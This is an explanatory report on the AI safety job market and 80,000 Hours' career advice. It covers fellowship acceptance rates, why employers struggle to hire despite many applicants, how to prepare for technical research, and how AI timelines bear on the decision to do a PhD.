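# 80,000 Hours' advice on persisting in AI safety careers despite a crowded job market

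## 80,000 Hours and the AI safety job market

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It now focuses mostly on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, and it tells readers that the field needs more people. Many people who follow this advice apply for jobs and training places and are repeatedly rejected. Whether and how they should keep trying depends partly on who is advising them and partly on the job market they are entering.

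80,000 Hours (2026) wrote in a May article, *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, that its current aims were to explain why and how to work on the dangers of advanced AI and to help people into jobs where they can do so. It writes for students and professionals, mostly aged 18 to 45, who have unusually high ability and an impartial concern for others' welfare. This choice of audience rests on an assumption that, in the most important areas, a few people achieve far more than the rest. An adviser who believes this has a reason to encourage many people to try for selective posts even if most of them will fail.

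80,000 Hours considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, but it writes for a much wider audience. In *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (2026), Arden Koehler said the organisation had 50 staff and that staff capacity was one of its biggest bottlenecks.

### Funding and the turn to AI

Donors pay for all of 80,000 Hours' work. By January 2026 they had given about £45 million, according to its *Our donors* page, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) is also the dominant funder of AI safety, the field 80,000 Hours recommends. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, guessed that it supplies well over half of the field's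 philanthropic money. 80,000 Hours and AI safety employers therefore often share a funder. 80,000 Hours discloses its own funding from Coefficient Giving in a footnote to its review of technical careers and on its job board's *Coefficient Giving* page, which lists the funder's vacancies. The shared funding makes 80,000 Hours' view of the field harder to treat as an outside opinion, though it is not evidence that the funder steers the advice.

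80,000 Hours has discussed the risks of AI since 2014 and has ranked them first among the world's problems since 2016, according to its homepage, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*. It kept covering other causes as well. In 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030, thought there was only a short time to influence laws and norms, and judged that they had too few writers to cover AI well along with everything else.

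The change affected some programmes more than others. Advisers had already been favouring people interested in AI risk. The job board kept vacancies from other causes but raised the bar for them. Writing changed most, as 80,000 Hours planned to publish almost no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI, though it kept the old ones online. It still wrote in the announcement that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. The 2026 strategy continues this focus. In it, 80,000 Hours estimates that AI able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work will arrive "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. It notes that it chose a deliberately conservative date so that the page would not become outdated.

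In a comment on the 2025 announcement, a reader named Rocky objected that 80,000 Hours was a trusted adviser with thirteen years' experience across many causes and would be hard to replace. Rocky asked the organisation to run its AI work under another name. A staff member replied that the existing website did not convey how urgent the team thought AI was, and that the general career guide would remain. 80,000 Hours has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers and now directs its new effort at one small field, which presumably increases competition for jobs there.

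### Who is speaking

80,000 Hours publishes its considered positions mainly in career reviews, articles that each assess one career path's impact and drawbacks, who suits it and how to enter it. Its AI careers page, *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, lists nine reviews of AI-focused paths, including technical research, governance and policy, security, advocacy and grantmaking. The reviews state the organisation's view even when one person wrote them. In the technical research review, the main text uses "we estimated" while the footnote on the same estimate uses "I estimated". The strategy article is a stronger statement of the team's collective view, since 80,000 Hours lists it among the pieces that the whole team signed.

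Guests on the 80,000 Hours podcast, who include researchers and officials, speak for themselves, and their career advice becomes the organisation's advice only if staff adopt it elsewhere. Staff also write under their own names on forums. For example, Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, answered a frustrated applicant on 13 February 2026 under the post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* and offered the answer as his own perspective.

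The job board is a curated list of vacancies that staff consider promising for impact or for building skills. A headhunting service suggests candidates to employers. Advising is a free video call with one member of staff, who can also make introductions, so the advice reflects one person's judgement of the caller's case. People must apply for a call using a form that takes about ten minutes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an automated system helps with the first review and can decide some applications without a person reading them, where staff are highly confident that it matches their own judgement. The same page reports that 76% of the people advised said they had changed their plans to something of higher impact. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many would have changed their plans anyway.

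People who the advisers turn down, or who never apply, can use an AI advisor instead. It requires no application, answers questions immediately and can read a CV. 80,000 Hours labels it experimental and warns that it "does not necessarily represent the views" of the organisation, so its answers are weaker evidence of what 80,000 Hours thinks than a career review is.

### Four terms

Much of the advice relies on the idea of *career capital*, which 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* archive defines as the skills, connections, credentials and money that can help a person have a bigger impact later. Benjamin Todd's *Career capital* (2026), a chapter of the organisation's career guide, concentrates on the first three. A job can be worth taking for its career capital even if it does little good directly. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* archive roughly defines *personal fit* as a person's chance of excelling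 in a particular job. Fit depends on both the person and the job, so a strong programmer may have excellent fit for an engineering job on a safety team but poor fit for running the team's office.

*Context* is working knowledge of AI safety's problems, its organisations and what people in the field currently think matters. Barnes used the word to explain why applicants with great credentials still fall short, since many of the roles "require high context" as well as a particular skillset. A field is *talent-constrained* when a shortage of suitable people limits what it can do more than a shortage of money does. MATS, a large research fellowship, applies the term to the whole effort to reduce risks from powerful AI, though as a training programme it has an interest in saying so. A talent-constrained field can still be hard to get a job in, because it can lack suitable people while turning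 away thousands of others.

### The size of the field

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Its career review *AI safety technical research* still gives that figure, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. A rough tally of AI safety organisations in September 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The tally left out many academics and company researchers who do similar work under other labels, and it probably overcounted staff at some broader institutes.

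The May 2026 strategy article says "only a few thousand people" work on the risks of advanced AI, compared with millions on conventional social issues. These figures count different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Zurek listed a reasonably reliable headcount for 2026 among the information that somebody should publish but nobody had.

### Getting into a fellowship, and out the other side

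Most researchers enter the field through a *fellowship*, a selective, temporary training placement that is usually funded. MATS now runs three a year, and its autumn 2026 fellows spend ten weeks with a mentor and receive $5,000 a month plus housing and travel. Zurek, who gathered what she could find on AI safety hiring from roughly the past three years, wrote that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026.

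Her acceptance figure comes from her own research, which she had not yet published, so readers could not check it. She also acknowledged that she had been around AI safety for four months, that several of her sources were old, and that most of her material outside grantmaking relied on a few prolific writers, above all Ryan Kidd and his colleagues at MATS.

Other programmes' numbers make the 3% believable without making it universal. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, gives its own rate as typically around 3% and the range for programmes like it as 1% to 5%. MATS was somewhat easier to enter in summer 2026. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of that intake, has 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. Nine in ten applicants passed the first screen. The steep losses came later, when a scoring system cut the pool to 804 and the mentors' own reviews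 cut it to 189 whom at least one research group was willing to rank. Odds also varied with the kind of work: 6.4% of those who ticked the empirical research track got an offer, against 3.8% for policy and strategy. (Applicants could tick several tracks.)

Each of these rates covers applications to a single programme. Someone who applies to eight fellowships is counted once in each of the eight rates, so a person's chance of getting in somewhere is higher than any single rate suggests. How much higher is unknown, because the same people may be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

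The reported outcomes are good for those who do get in. MATS states that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the area. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reached a similar figure from the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. He called it directional because he had worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of "working in AI safety". His sample covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and a third of them are MATS alumni, so it is weak evidence that other programmes do as well as MATS. MATS (2026), the wider analysis of MATS selection data, describes the alumni survey as opt-in and skewed towards successful alumni. Zurek thought the true share across all late-stage fellowships was unlikely to be much above 80% and quite possibly lower, particularly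 for short or remote programmes.

The old placement rate is also hard to reconcile with the new number of fellows. MATS trained 446 fellows in its first four years, and the 2026 total across all programmes would be about five times that. If 80% of them stayed, the field would have to absorb between 1,600 and 2,000 people, more than the whole 2025 tally. Some fellows take two fellowships, so the number of people is smaller, and some will find work in companies and governments that the tally missed. Even so, the record of small cohorts before 2025 is a poor forecast for someone who finishes a fellowship now.

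### Three meanings of "crowded"

AI safety jobs attract many applicants, which may be what people mean when they call the market crowded. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), a set of interviews with job-seekers and people on the hiring side, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects position. But the number of applications is a poor measure of competition. Some recruiters in the same interviews complained of CVs tailored so closely to the advertisement that they could not be genuine, and of candidates who could not discuss the experience they had listed. The odds of getting the special projects position were therefore probably better than 1 in 670 for a serious candidate.

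A market can also be crowded because it has few posts. AI safety has a few thousand workers in total, and some specialisms are tiny, with Zurek citing an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. In a market this small, a good candidate can lose to another good candidate and learn nothing about their own ability. Money alone does not create more posts quickly, since someone has to manage the new staff.

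The remaining sense is that few applicants meet the bar. Only this sense fits easily with the claim that the field is talent-constrained, and evidence supports it. Zurek found that several fellowships took fewer people than they had room for. She also reported, based on anecdotes, that openings for generalists often drew hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfied the employer. The interviews also describe positions that stayed empty for months.

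It is less certain how well employers can identify who meets the bar. In the MATS selection data, all the application information combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Those figures cover only people who were admitted, which understates the link, but they still leave plenty of room for capable applicants to have been rejected. The shortage of qualified candidates is also not universal. One hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately, so for employers in that position, jobs are scarcer than candidates.

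## Why 80,000 Hours says more people are needed when so many are rejected

Nicolae, a frustrated applicant, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why people with strong credentials kept failing to get jobs in fields that supposedly needed them. Conor Barnes answered in February 2026 that applicants may lack context or the exact skills. He added, under the heading *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, that an organisation may need more people but lack the management capacity to absorb them, because each new person adds coordination work. Barnes thought Nicolae had underrated this.

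Barnes listed these reasons separately, but they are connected, because the shortage of managers has raised the amount of context an applicant needs. Suppose a safety team has money for five researchers but only one manager, who can supervise two. The team can hire two people at most, and a poor hire would use up half of its supervision. It therefore waits for candidates who need little guidance, and these are mostly people who already know the field. If none apply, the post can stay empty even after hundreds of applications.

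Barnes had made a broader point in July 2025, replying to a job-seeker whose post, *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, argued that the supply of candidates had far outrun demand. Barnes wrote that even if the movement had enough talent, the problems it works on would still need many more people, whether or not effective altruist organisations had vacancies. He added that almost all impactful jobs are outside those organisations. On this reading, "we need more people" refers to how much work there is to do, and is little guide to how many employers are hiring. The claim is defensible, but applicants who hear it from an organisation with a job board will probably think it is about jobs too.

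### People who never apply

Laura González Salmerón, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, also tried to explain why some suitable people do not apply. In a 2025 conference workshop, *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, she said she spoke only for herself and was not sure she had a great answer. Job-seekers told her about rejection emails that mentioned hundreds of applicants, while some employers told her that these job-seekers were not applying and asked her where they were.

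She thought some skills really were scarce. She also suspected that people miss suitable jobs because they do not hear about them, because applying takes too much time and emotional effort, or because they wrongly assume they would be a poor fit. Some jobs are hard to hear about because employers commonly run closed rounds, in which they consider a few people referred by their contacts, and some would hire the right person without having a vacancy.

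González Salmerón offered her own career as evidence that people rule themselves out. Most of the job offers she had received in the previous couple of years were for jobs she knew about but did not plan to apply for until the hiring manager wrote to her. She called this pure luck. A commenter in the July 2025 discussion disagreed, arguing that a good reputation in such a small community is not an accident. Either way, the system favours people whom somebody already remembers over capable strangers.

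One of Barnes' colleagues argued in the same discussion that many vacancies must attract few committed applicants. The job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and the colleague guessed that 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, too few to send hundreds of applicants to every job. The argument leaves out applicants from outside the movement. The colleague's only application data came from five hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours, which drew between 91 and 137 applicants each.

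Employers' use of the headhunting service is better evidence that they do not find the people they want through advertisements alone. Lucia De Santis of 80,000 Hours reported in a 2026 recruitment post that the service had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. It had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, so most searches presumably end without a placement, though some recent ones may still lead to hires. Fortune (2026) reported that over a third of recruiters elsewhere also felt more pressure to hire faster and find overlooked candidates with high potential.

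### Comparative advantage

González Salmerón had one more hypothesis, that people compete for jobs they are good at when many others are good at them too. It relies on a distinction from economics. A person has an *absolute advantage* in a job if they would do it better than someone else. They have a *comparative advantage* in it if they would give up less than the other person by doing it. Suppose Priya and Tom are choosing between a research job and a policy job, with one vacancy in each, and these numbers measure what each would achieve in a year:

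| | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | 9 | 2 |

Priya has the absolute advantage in both jobs and is better at research than policy. If she takes the research job and Tom takes the policy job, they achieve 12 points between them, compared with 17 if they swap. Priya gives up 2 points by working in policy, while Tom would give up 7, so her comparative advantage is in policy.

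González Salmerón's own example was people with technical backgrounds who concentrate on safety research and do not consider policy, communications or operations. She said she was not telling any particular person to switch. The arithmetic is also much simpler than the real choice, because nobody can compare the value of a year of policy work and a year of research so precisely, and Priya does not know Tom's numbers. She also needs a policy employer willing to hire her.

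### The skills in short supply

Employers struggle most, according to González Salmerón, to find people who combine relevant experience with context. She named six groups:

- managers who are decent at managing
- experienced researchers with *research taste*, meaning that they can think of their own projects and judge which matter most
- founders who can start a project from nothing
- generalists who solve problems without much guidance
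- communications specialists, including writers who can make technical subjects accessible and people who can judge when and how to share information
- "amplifiers", her word for people who are happy to increase the impact of others, such as research managers and operations staff.

As she pointed out, the shortage of managers also creates demand for independent generalists, because employers want staff who can do well without a manager. Most of the skills on this list take years to acquire, so a recent graduate who has read that the field needs more people may have few of them yet.

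### What employers said in interviews

MATS Research collected employers' views in *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical safety, with fewer on governance. Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions, so it cannot show what share of employers held each view. It also concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, and MATS has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a fellowship.

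The interviews support Barnes' point about management capacity. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even when there is money to hire more. Employers who cannot spare time for training therefore look for people who can work almost alone from the start. But Barnes' explanation does not cover some larger organisations, which had the capacity to supervise more staff and could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

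Some rejected applicants lack contacts, although Barnes' word "context" suggests that they lack knowledge. MATS Research found that the strongest signal for employers was having worked with the candidate directly or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. General academic references carried little weight because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. An applicant could study AI safety for a year and still know nobody in the field who would vouch for them.

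In governance, many technically strong candidates did not understand how government works, such as which agencies exist or how policy gets made. Interviewees thought people had to learn much of this by working in or near government. This is a difficulty for the technical people González Salmerón would like to consider policy.

Employers also expected AI to change whom they need. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Technical employers still strongly preferred researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, but most expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A reader who asked how well the report's 2024 edition had held up was told that MATS had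 not expressly checked. These forecasts are therefore a poor basis for choosing a specialism, though they add to the evidence that beginners face rising standards.

The interviews say nothing about whether good candidates are failing to apply, because Teichman spoke only to employers and funders.

### The February 2026 dispute

Nicolae was not satisfied with Barnes' answer and argued, in a reply under *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally choose whoever can produce results soonest with the least supervision. To the people turned down, the market seems to have plenty of applicants and employers with very narrow hiring criteria.

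Nicolae also thought Barnes' point about management capacity undermined the call for more people. If organisations cannot absorb new staff, Nicolae argued, they lack managers and good organisational design, and money should go into middle management, onboarding and training. Nicolae compared AI safety with technology companies during the pandemic, which urgently needed staff and were willing to train imperfect candidates, and said employers who expect a crisis within five to ten years should be doing the same. Another commenter, NickLaing, asked whether the field needed more jobs before it needed more people.

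The comparison with technology companies is the weakest part of this argument. Ian Turner noted elsewhere in the thread that an employer the size of Google, which had nearly 50,000 staff in 2013, can take more risk on any one hire than a small nonprofit can. Nicolae's point about managers is stronger. Recruiting more beginners doesn't ease a shortage of managers until some of those beginners become managers, and that depends on somebody having the time to train them now.

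Alex Parry argued that employers cause part of the shortage. In Parry's view, they ask for experienced managers but give so much weight to experience within effective altruism that people with a couple of years in the movement can beat outsiders who have held far more responsibility. Parry relied on conversations with mid-career professionals, some of whom had presumably been passed over in this way. Still, the weight that MATS's interviewees gave to trusted references makes the complaint plausible.

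Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several charities in the movement, was more sympathetic to employers. She wrote that organisations should grow only while they remain cost-effective, and that the movement had little expertise in growing them well. That explains why employers are cautious, but not why funders aren't spending more on the expertise.

Barnes had referred readers to a recent blog post for more detail, but he did not return to the thread to answer the question about funding for management and training. He also did not say there whether employers should take on more juniors or whether 80,000 Hours was being candid enough about the job market.

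### Whether to state the odds

Ebenezer Dukakis illustrated the complaint about candour with a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over a city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, but the people who drove across town will be annoyed and may not come back. Dukakis thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should mention that it had enough for only 50. Another commenter, who had small children in the family and a demanding job, wanted to know before applying whether employers could fill every post with elite graduates.

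Zarosa doubted that anyone could state the odds without deterring the rare people employers need. Barnes' colleague had argued in July 2025 that some people are naturally under-confident and that their confidence is a poor guide to their skill. If so, a discouraging notice would put off some strong candidates along with the weak ones.

Anaeli V. took the opposite view, that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be about as good and everyone else would save their time. Whether that is true depends on how well employers can choose. If ability follows a bell curve and an employer could always spot the best applicant, the best of 500 would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than the best of 50. Real selection is much less accurate, and at the accuracy found in the MATS selection data, the advantage shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. An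 employer might reasonably want that for an important post, but 450 more people would have to apply. The advantage could be larger if 80,000 Hours is right that a few people achieve far more than the rest, since a bell curve would then understate how good the best applicants are.

Nobody in the discussion had evidence on how many good candidates a plain statement of the odds would deter. Pivotal already publishes its typical acceptance rate, so other organisations could do the same and see whether it deters good candidates.

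### The METR offer

Some people in the field think applicants pay too much attention to rejection rates. In another forum discussion, a 19-year-old student guessed that about 80% of the effective altruists who want to do AI safety research fail to get a job or funding. A former employee of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, replied that many people had said they wanted to work there. The employee had therefore offered a free trip to an interview to anyone who scored well on one of the tests METR gives to AI models, even with no work history, but nobody accepted. The former employee advised the student to ignore raw rejection rates and look at what particular jobs require.

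A critic replied that the offer had been very hard to find. It was on a Twitter account with 418 followers, which the former employee had linked to from a comment in the middle of a long thread. The former employee broadly agreed, but said that people face much lower rejection rates if they follow those they want to work with and apply for the jobs those people post.

The story shows that an opening with a clear standard can attract nobody while other jobs in the field attract hundreds. It is weak evidence that capable people are passing up chances, because few of them may have seen this one. Some may also have tried the test, failed and kept quiet, as the former employee acknowledged. Passing would have earned only an interview, and METR could still have rejected the candidate afterward.

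The former employee also joked that an 80% rejection rate would make AI safety a tenth as selective as Walmart. But the student's 80% was a guess at how many people never get in anywhere, while a retailer's rejection rate covers applications to a single employer. The most selective fellowships are a fairer comparison, and they are about as selective as Walmart is in the joke.

### The same complaint in 2019

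Applicants were making this complaint long before 80,000 Hours put AI at the centre of its work. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a 2019 forum post, a rejected applicant imagined the movement begging for people and then, 20 applications later, explaining that "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". *The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented people, particularly recent graduates, disillusioned and without jobs.

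80,000 Hours had already tried to correct the impression that a "talent gap" makes jobs in effective altruism easy to get. Benjamin Todd wrote in November 2018 that it doesn't, because the term means a lack of specific skills, and that "skill bottleneck" was a better name. Barnes makes almost exactly the same point in the remark about applicants with great credentials and the wrong skillset.

In 2019, a contractor about to join 80,000 Hours' staff wrote, in a personal capacity, that its content might have contributed to the frustration in other ways too. It gave too much prominence to jobs at effective altruist organisations because its staff knew those best. It had also shifted its focus to mid-career and senior jobs without stressing enough that younger readers would need to build up to them. The contractor noted that Todd's clarifications came only after the confusion was widespread and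 had not helped as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped.

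## Building career capital for technical research, and how long to spend on it

For technical research, 80,000 Hours does tell younger readers how to build up to the jobs it recommends. Benjamin Hilton wrote its career review of AI safety technical research and read it aloud for a podcast episode, *Career review* (2023). He distinguished empirical research, or experiments on existing AI systems, from theoretical research, which is mostly mathematics and careful argument about future ones. *Research leads* propose projects and manage a team, while *research contributors* carry them out. Many contributors in empirical research are engineers.

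### From the basics to a first job

Beginners start with programming in Python, then some calculus, linear algebra and probability, then the basics of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. 80,000 Hours thinks programming and practical machine learning matter much more than the maths. It encourages people to try a little before committing much, since a complete beginner can take less than 20 minutes to write a program that reminds them to take breaks. It also advises them to find out what a particular job requires before spending hundreds of hours studying, because people learn a lot at work.

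People who have the basics can compare themselves with some rough standards:

| Aim | Rough test of fit | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours | Often unnecessary |
| Software engineer on a safety team | Add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks | Often unnecessary |
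| Theoretical researcher | Could have entered a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science | Common in industry, nearly essential in academia |
| Research lead | Could enter a top-20 machine learning PhD, which probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference | The vast majority have one |

The first test comes from Google DeepMind's safety team and the second from a hiring manager at Anthropic. Both described candidates they would want to interview, so passing either test does not guarantee a job. A few hundred hours is about two months of full-time work, or most of a year of evenings and weekends.

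AI coding tools have also changed what these tests measure. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that every engineer was now in effect managing ten AI agents, and that reviewing code had become the bottleneck. Candidates can presumably reproduce a paper much faster with such agents, but doing so reveals less about their own programming. Being able to explain how they checked the result may now be better evidence of skill.

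After learning the basics, future contributors usually gain experience in industry as software engineers at a large technology company or a promising start-up, and many then move into machine learning engineering. Future leads can do the same and move up later, or they can go through academia and do a PhD, which takes four to six years. They may first need to spend a year or two as a research assistant to earn publications and references. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that getting into a good PhD programme takes a fair bit of luck.

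People who cannot yet get a job or a place on a programme can reproduce papers on their own and publish the code. Anyone planning to spend more than about 100 hours on this should first ask for feedback on which papers to choose. Aspiring theorists can spend 10 to 100 hours reading about a problem, then about as long trying to come up with new ideas about it. Many of the people 80,000 Hours talks to try to learn alone. It thinks this can suit some people but is fairly hard for many, because they have much less structure and mentorship. Studying alone also doesn't provide the trusted references that employers told MATS Research they valued most.

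### Engineering as preparation and fallback

Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team at 80,000 Hours, recommended in a forum comment that people work in software or machine learning engineering before moving to safety. He thought this would improve their chances and give them "a very solid plan B". He added that many safety jobs are hard to get even with experience. An engineer who never gets one still has a well-paid profession, whereas someone who spent the same years on unpaid safety projects may not.

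In 2021, 80,000 Hours had similarly argued that a PhD in machine learning kept other careers open, including AI policy, applied AI and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income).

How safe engineering is as a fallback depends on automation. Todd expected skills closely involved in building AI to become more valuable until AI can do nearly all the work, because whatever people still have to do becomes the bottleneck. But the employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors. The fallback is therefore safer for someone with a few years' experience than for a student who has not yet had an engineering job.

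### What changed between 2021 and 2026

In the 2021 review, 80,000 Hours said the first step was usually a PhD at a good university, though people who preferred engineering could take a master's degree or train in industry. It described funding as plentiful and thought the field mainly needed more people who could use it, but it advised readers to consider whether they had a reasonable chance of getting one of the top jobs. A commenter replied that a PhD might matter less than it used to, and asked for more on the downsides of starting one if transformative AI might come soon.

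In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours was more cautious about jobs and less insistent on a PhD. It wrote that the roles "can be very hard to get" and that preparing for them might take several years, though exceptionally talented people had sometimes moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year. The August 2026 copy still includes these sentences, and in it 80,000 Hours also attributes the difficulty to a shortage of managers.

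Staff have revised names and labels more than substance. They replaced AI "labs" with AI "companies", and ARC Evals with METR, its current name. In 2023 they gave the headcount of about 300 as current. They now date it to 2022 but have not replaced it. The median pay of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area is for 2020, and Hilton looked it up in January 2022. The list of employers still gives GPT-4 as the example of OpenAI's language models.

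These details don't undermine the basic route, but the fellowships' acceptance rates are a better guide to how competitive the field is now than a warning written in 2023.

### Does the PhD decision depend on timelines?

80,000 Hours also kept its 2023 argument about PhDs and AI timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will transform society. 80,000 Hours thinks a transformation by the end of the 2030s is plausible, which seems to be a reason not to spend five years on a doctorate. It nevertheless argues that timelines should not affect the decision much, for four reasons:

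- Jobs differ so much in impact, and people differ so much in fit, that choosing the right path probably matters more than avoiding a delay.
- Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, which lowers the expected cost of waiting.
- A student with a good supervisor and topic can do useful research during the PhD.
- A student who learns that time is shorter than expected can drop out.

Since then, informed people have come to take much earlier dates seriously. Todd said several forecasters with good records had told him there was a 10% chance that AI would be able to do AI research itself by the end of 2026. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not.

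Todd summarised the possibilities in three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030, perhaps as early as 2028. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades.

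A rough calculation shows how much the choice of scenario matters. Suppose that someone can start either a safety job or a five-year PhD in 2027, that the PhD produces nothing useful until it ends, and that human research stops mattering once AI can do it.

| AI takes over research in | Years of work without a PhD | Years of work after a PhD | How much more the person must achieve per year for the PhD to break even |
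|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 2034 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 times |
| 2055 | 28 | 23 | 1.2 times |
| Any of these, with equal chances | 12.3 on average | 8.3 on average | 1.5 times |

If the chances are equal, the PhD only has to make the person one and a half times as productive. A student who started in 2023 and expected AI to take over at the end of 2039 would have needed about the same gain. If a doctorate turns a contributor into a lead, a gain of that size is believable, so the first two of 80,000 Hours' reasons hold up better than the recent forecasts might suggest.

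But they depend on the plateau, which accounts for most of the working years. Without it, and with equal chances of the two earlier dates, the PhD would have to make the person 4.5 times as productive. The years before an early arrival may also be worth more than the others, since fewer people will have prepared for it. If those years count ten times as much, the figure in the last row rises from 1.5 to 2.2. The decision therefore depends on timelines, mostly on how likely a long plateau is.

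The calculation also assumes that the person has a safety job to turn down, and most applicants don't. If they would otherwise spend a few years in engineering to prepare, a PhD delays them less.

Whether a PhD is useful work in itself is harder to judge in general, because it depends on the supervisor and the topic. If it is useful, the figures above are too pessimistic about the PhD. However, students choose a topic years before finishing, and in a fast-moving field it may go out of date. Academics may also have weaker tools. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours notes that researchers inside these companies may have stronger models and more computing power than those outside.

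The option to drop out is the weakest of the four reasons. Leaving a PhD is easy, but the student then needs another position. Daniel Ziegler, whom 80,000 Hours profiled in 2021, left a doctorate at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Now that even fellowships are so selective, few students can count on doing the same. They might also have little warning if AI progress speeds up. Todd cited an estimate by Forethought, a research group, that automated AI research could plausibly fit five years of progress into one.

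### Todd's advice by career stage

Todd gave the interview to promote his book, also called *80,000 Hours*. *Your Biggest Lever*, another podcast interview with him, from The Cognitive Revolution, describes the book as fully rewritten and gives its re-release date as 26 May 2026, ten years after the first edition. He said the book includes his own best guesses, so it is safer to treat his advice on timelines as his own view than as the organisation's.

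Todd weighed two opposing arguments. One is that people should plan for the fastest scenario, because it is the most dangerous and the world is least prepared for it. The other is that most young people could do little in that scenario. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concluded that most people should plan for AI arriving somewhat later than in the fastest scenario. Younger people have more reason to invest in career capital and aim for the medium-term scenario, while established people have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the short-term one.

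He described the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of extra help. If impact is ability multiplied by that value, however, the best time to start depends on how fast each changes. Suppose another year of training makes someone 30% more useful while the value of any given contribution falls by 20%. Waiting a year then increases their impact slightly, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the value falls by 25%, waiting reduces their impact, because 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, and they should start now. Nobody can measure either rate this precisely, but a student and a senior engineer can reach different decisions from the same forecast because another year of training may improve their abilities by different amounts.

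The episode also covers how to break into AI safety in three months. Todd's steps are to take a crash course in the field's problems and organisations, choose a broad role, talk to as many people in the field as possible, send many applications, and do a portfolio project if time allows. He suggested asking people what to do next to be in the best position for a particular job three months later.

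Todd's three months is compatible with the several years that the career review allows for, because he was not promising a research job after three months of study. He was also talking about operations, communications and policy, where people can use skills from earlier jobs. He told listeners who got no offers to spend the next one or two years learning a useful skill, in any field that teaches it, or to help from their existing job, for example by donating. For a beginner in technical research, spending those years learning a skill is close to the engineering route in the career review.

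The two do conflict over the PhD. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033, which could be too late even for Todd's middle scenario. AI timelines are therefore important to the decision under his approach, but the review still says they hardly matter.

### Preparing for an opening

In her 2025 workshop, González Salmerón also cautioned that people could focus so much on having an impact immediately that they miss a chance to have a critical one in a year or two. She does expect AI to change the world soon, and shares the sense of urgency "to an extent".

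González Salmerón's main example came from policy. Before AI was popular, there were almost no jobs in AI policy, so some people built careers in unrelated policy areas while reading about AI and meeting people in the field. When GPT-4 came out and governments suddenly wanted advice, these people knew both policy and AI, and they gained unusual influence. She thought the same could happen in technical safety. Someone who could get a job that would make them good at cybersecurity or management might do better to take it and wait for an opening, even if the job did little good in the meantime. She also recommended saving money, in case the opening came with a pay cut or a move to an expensive city.

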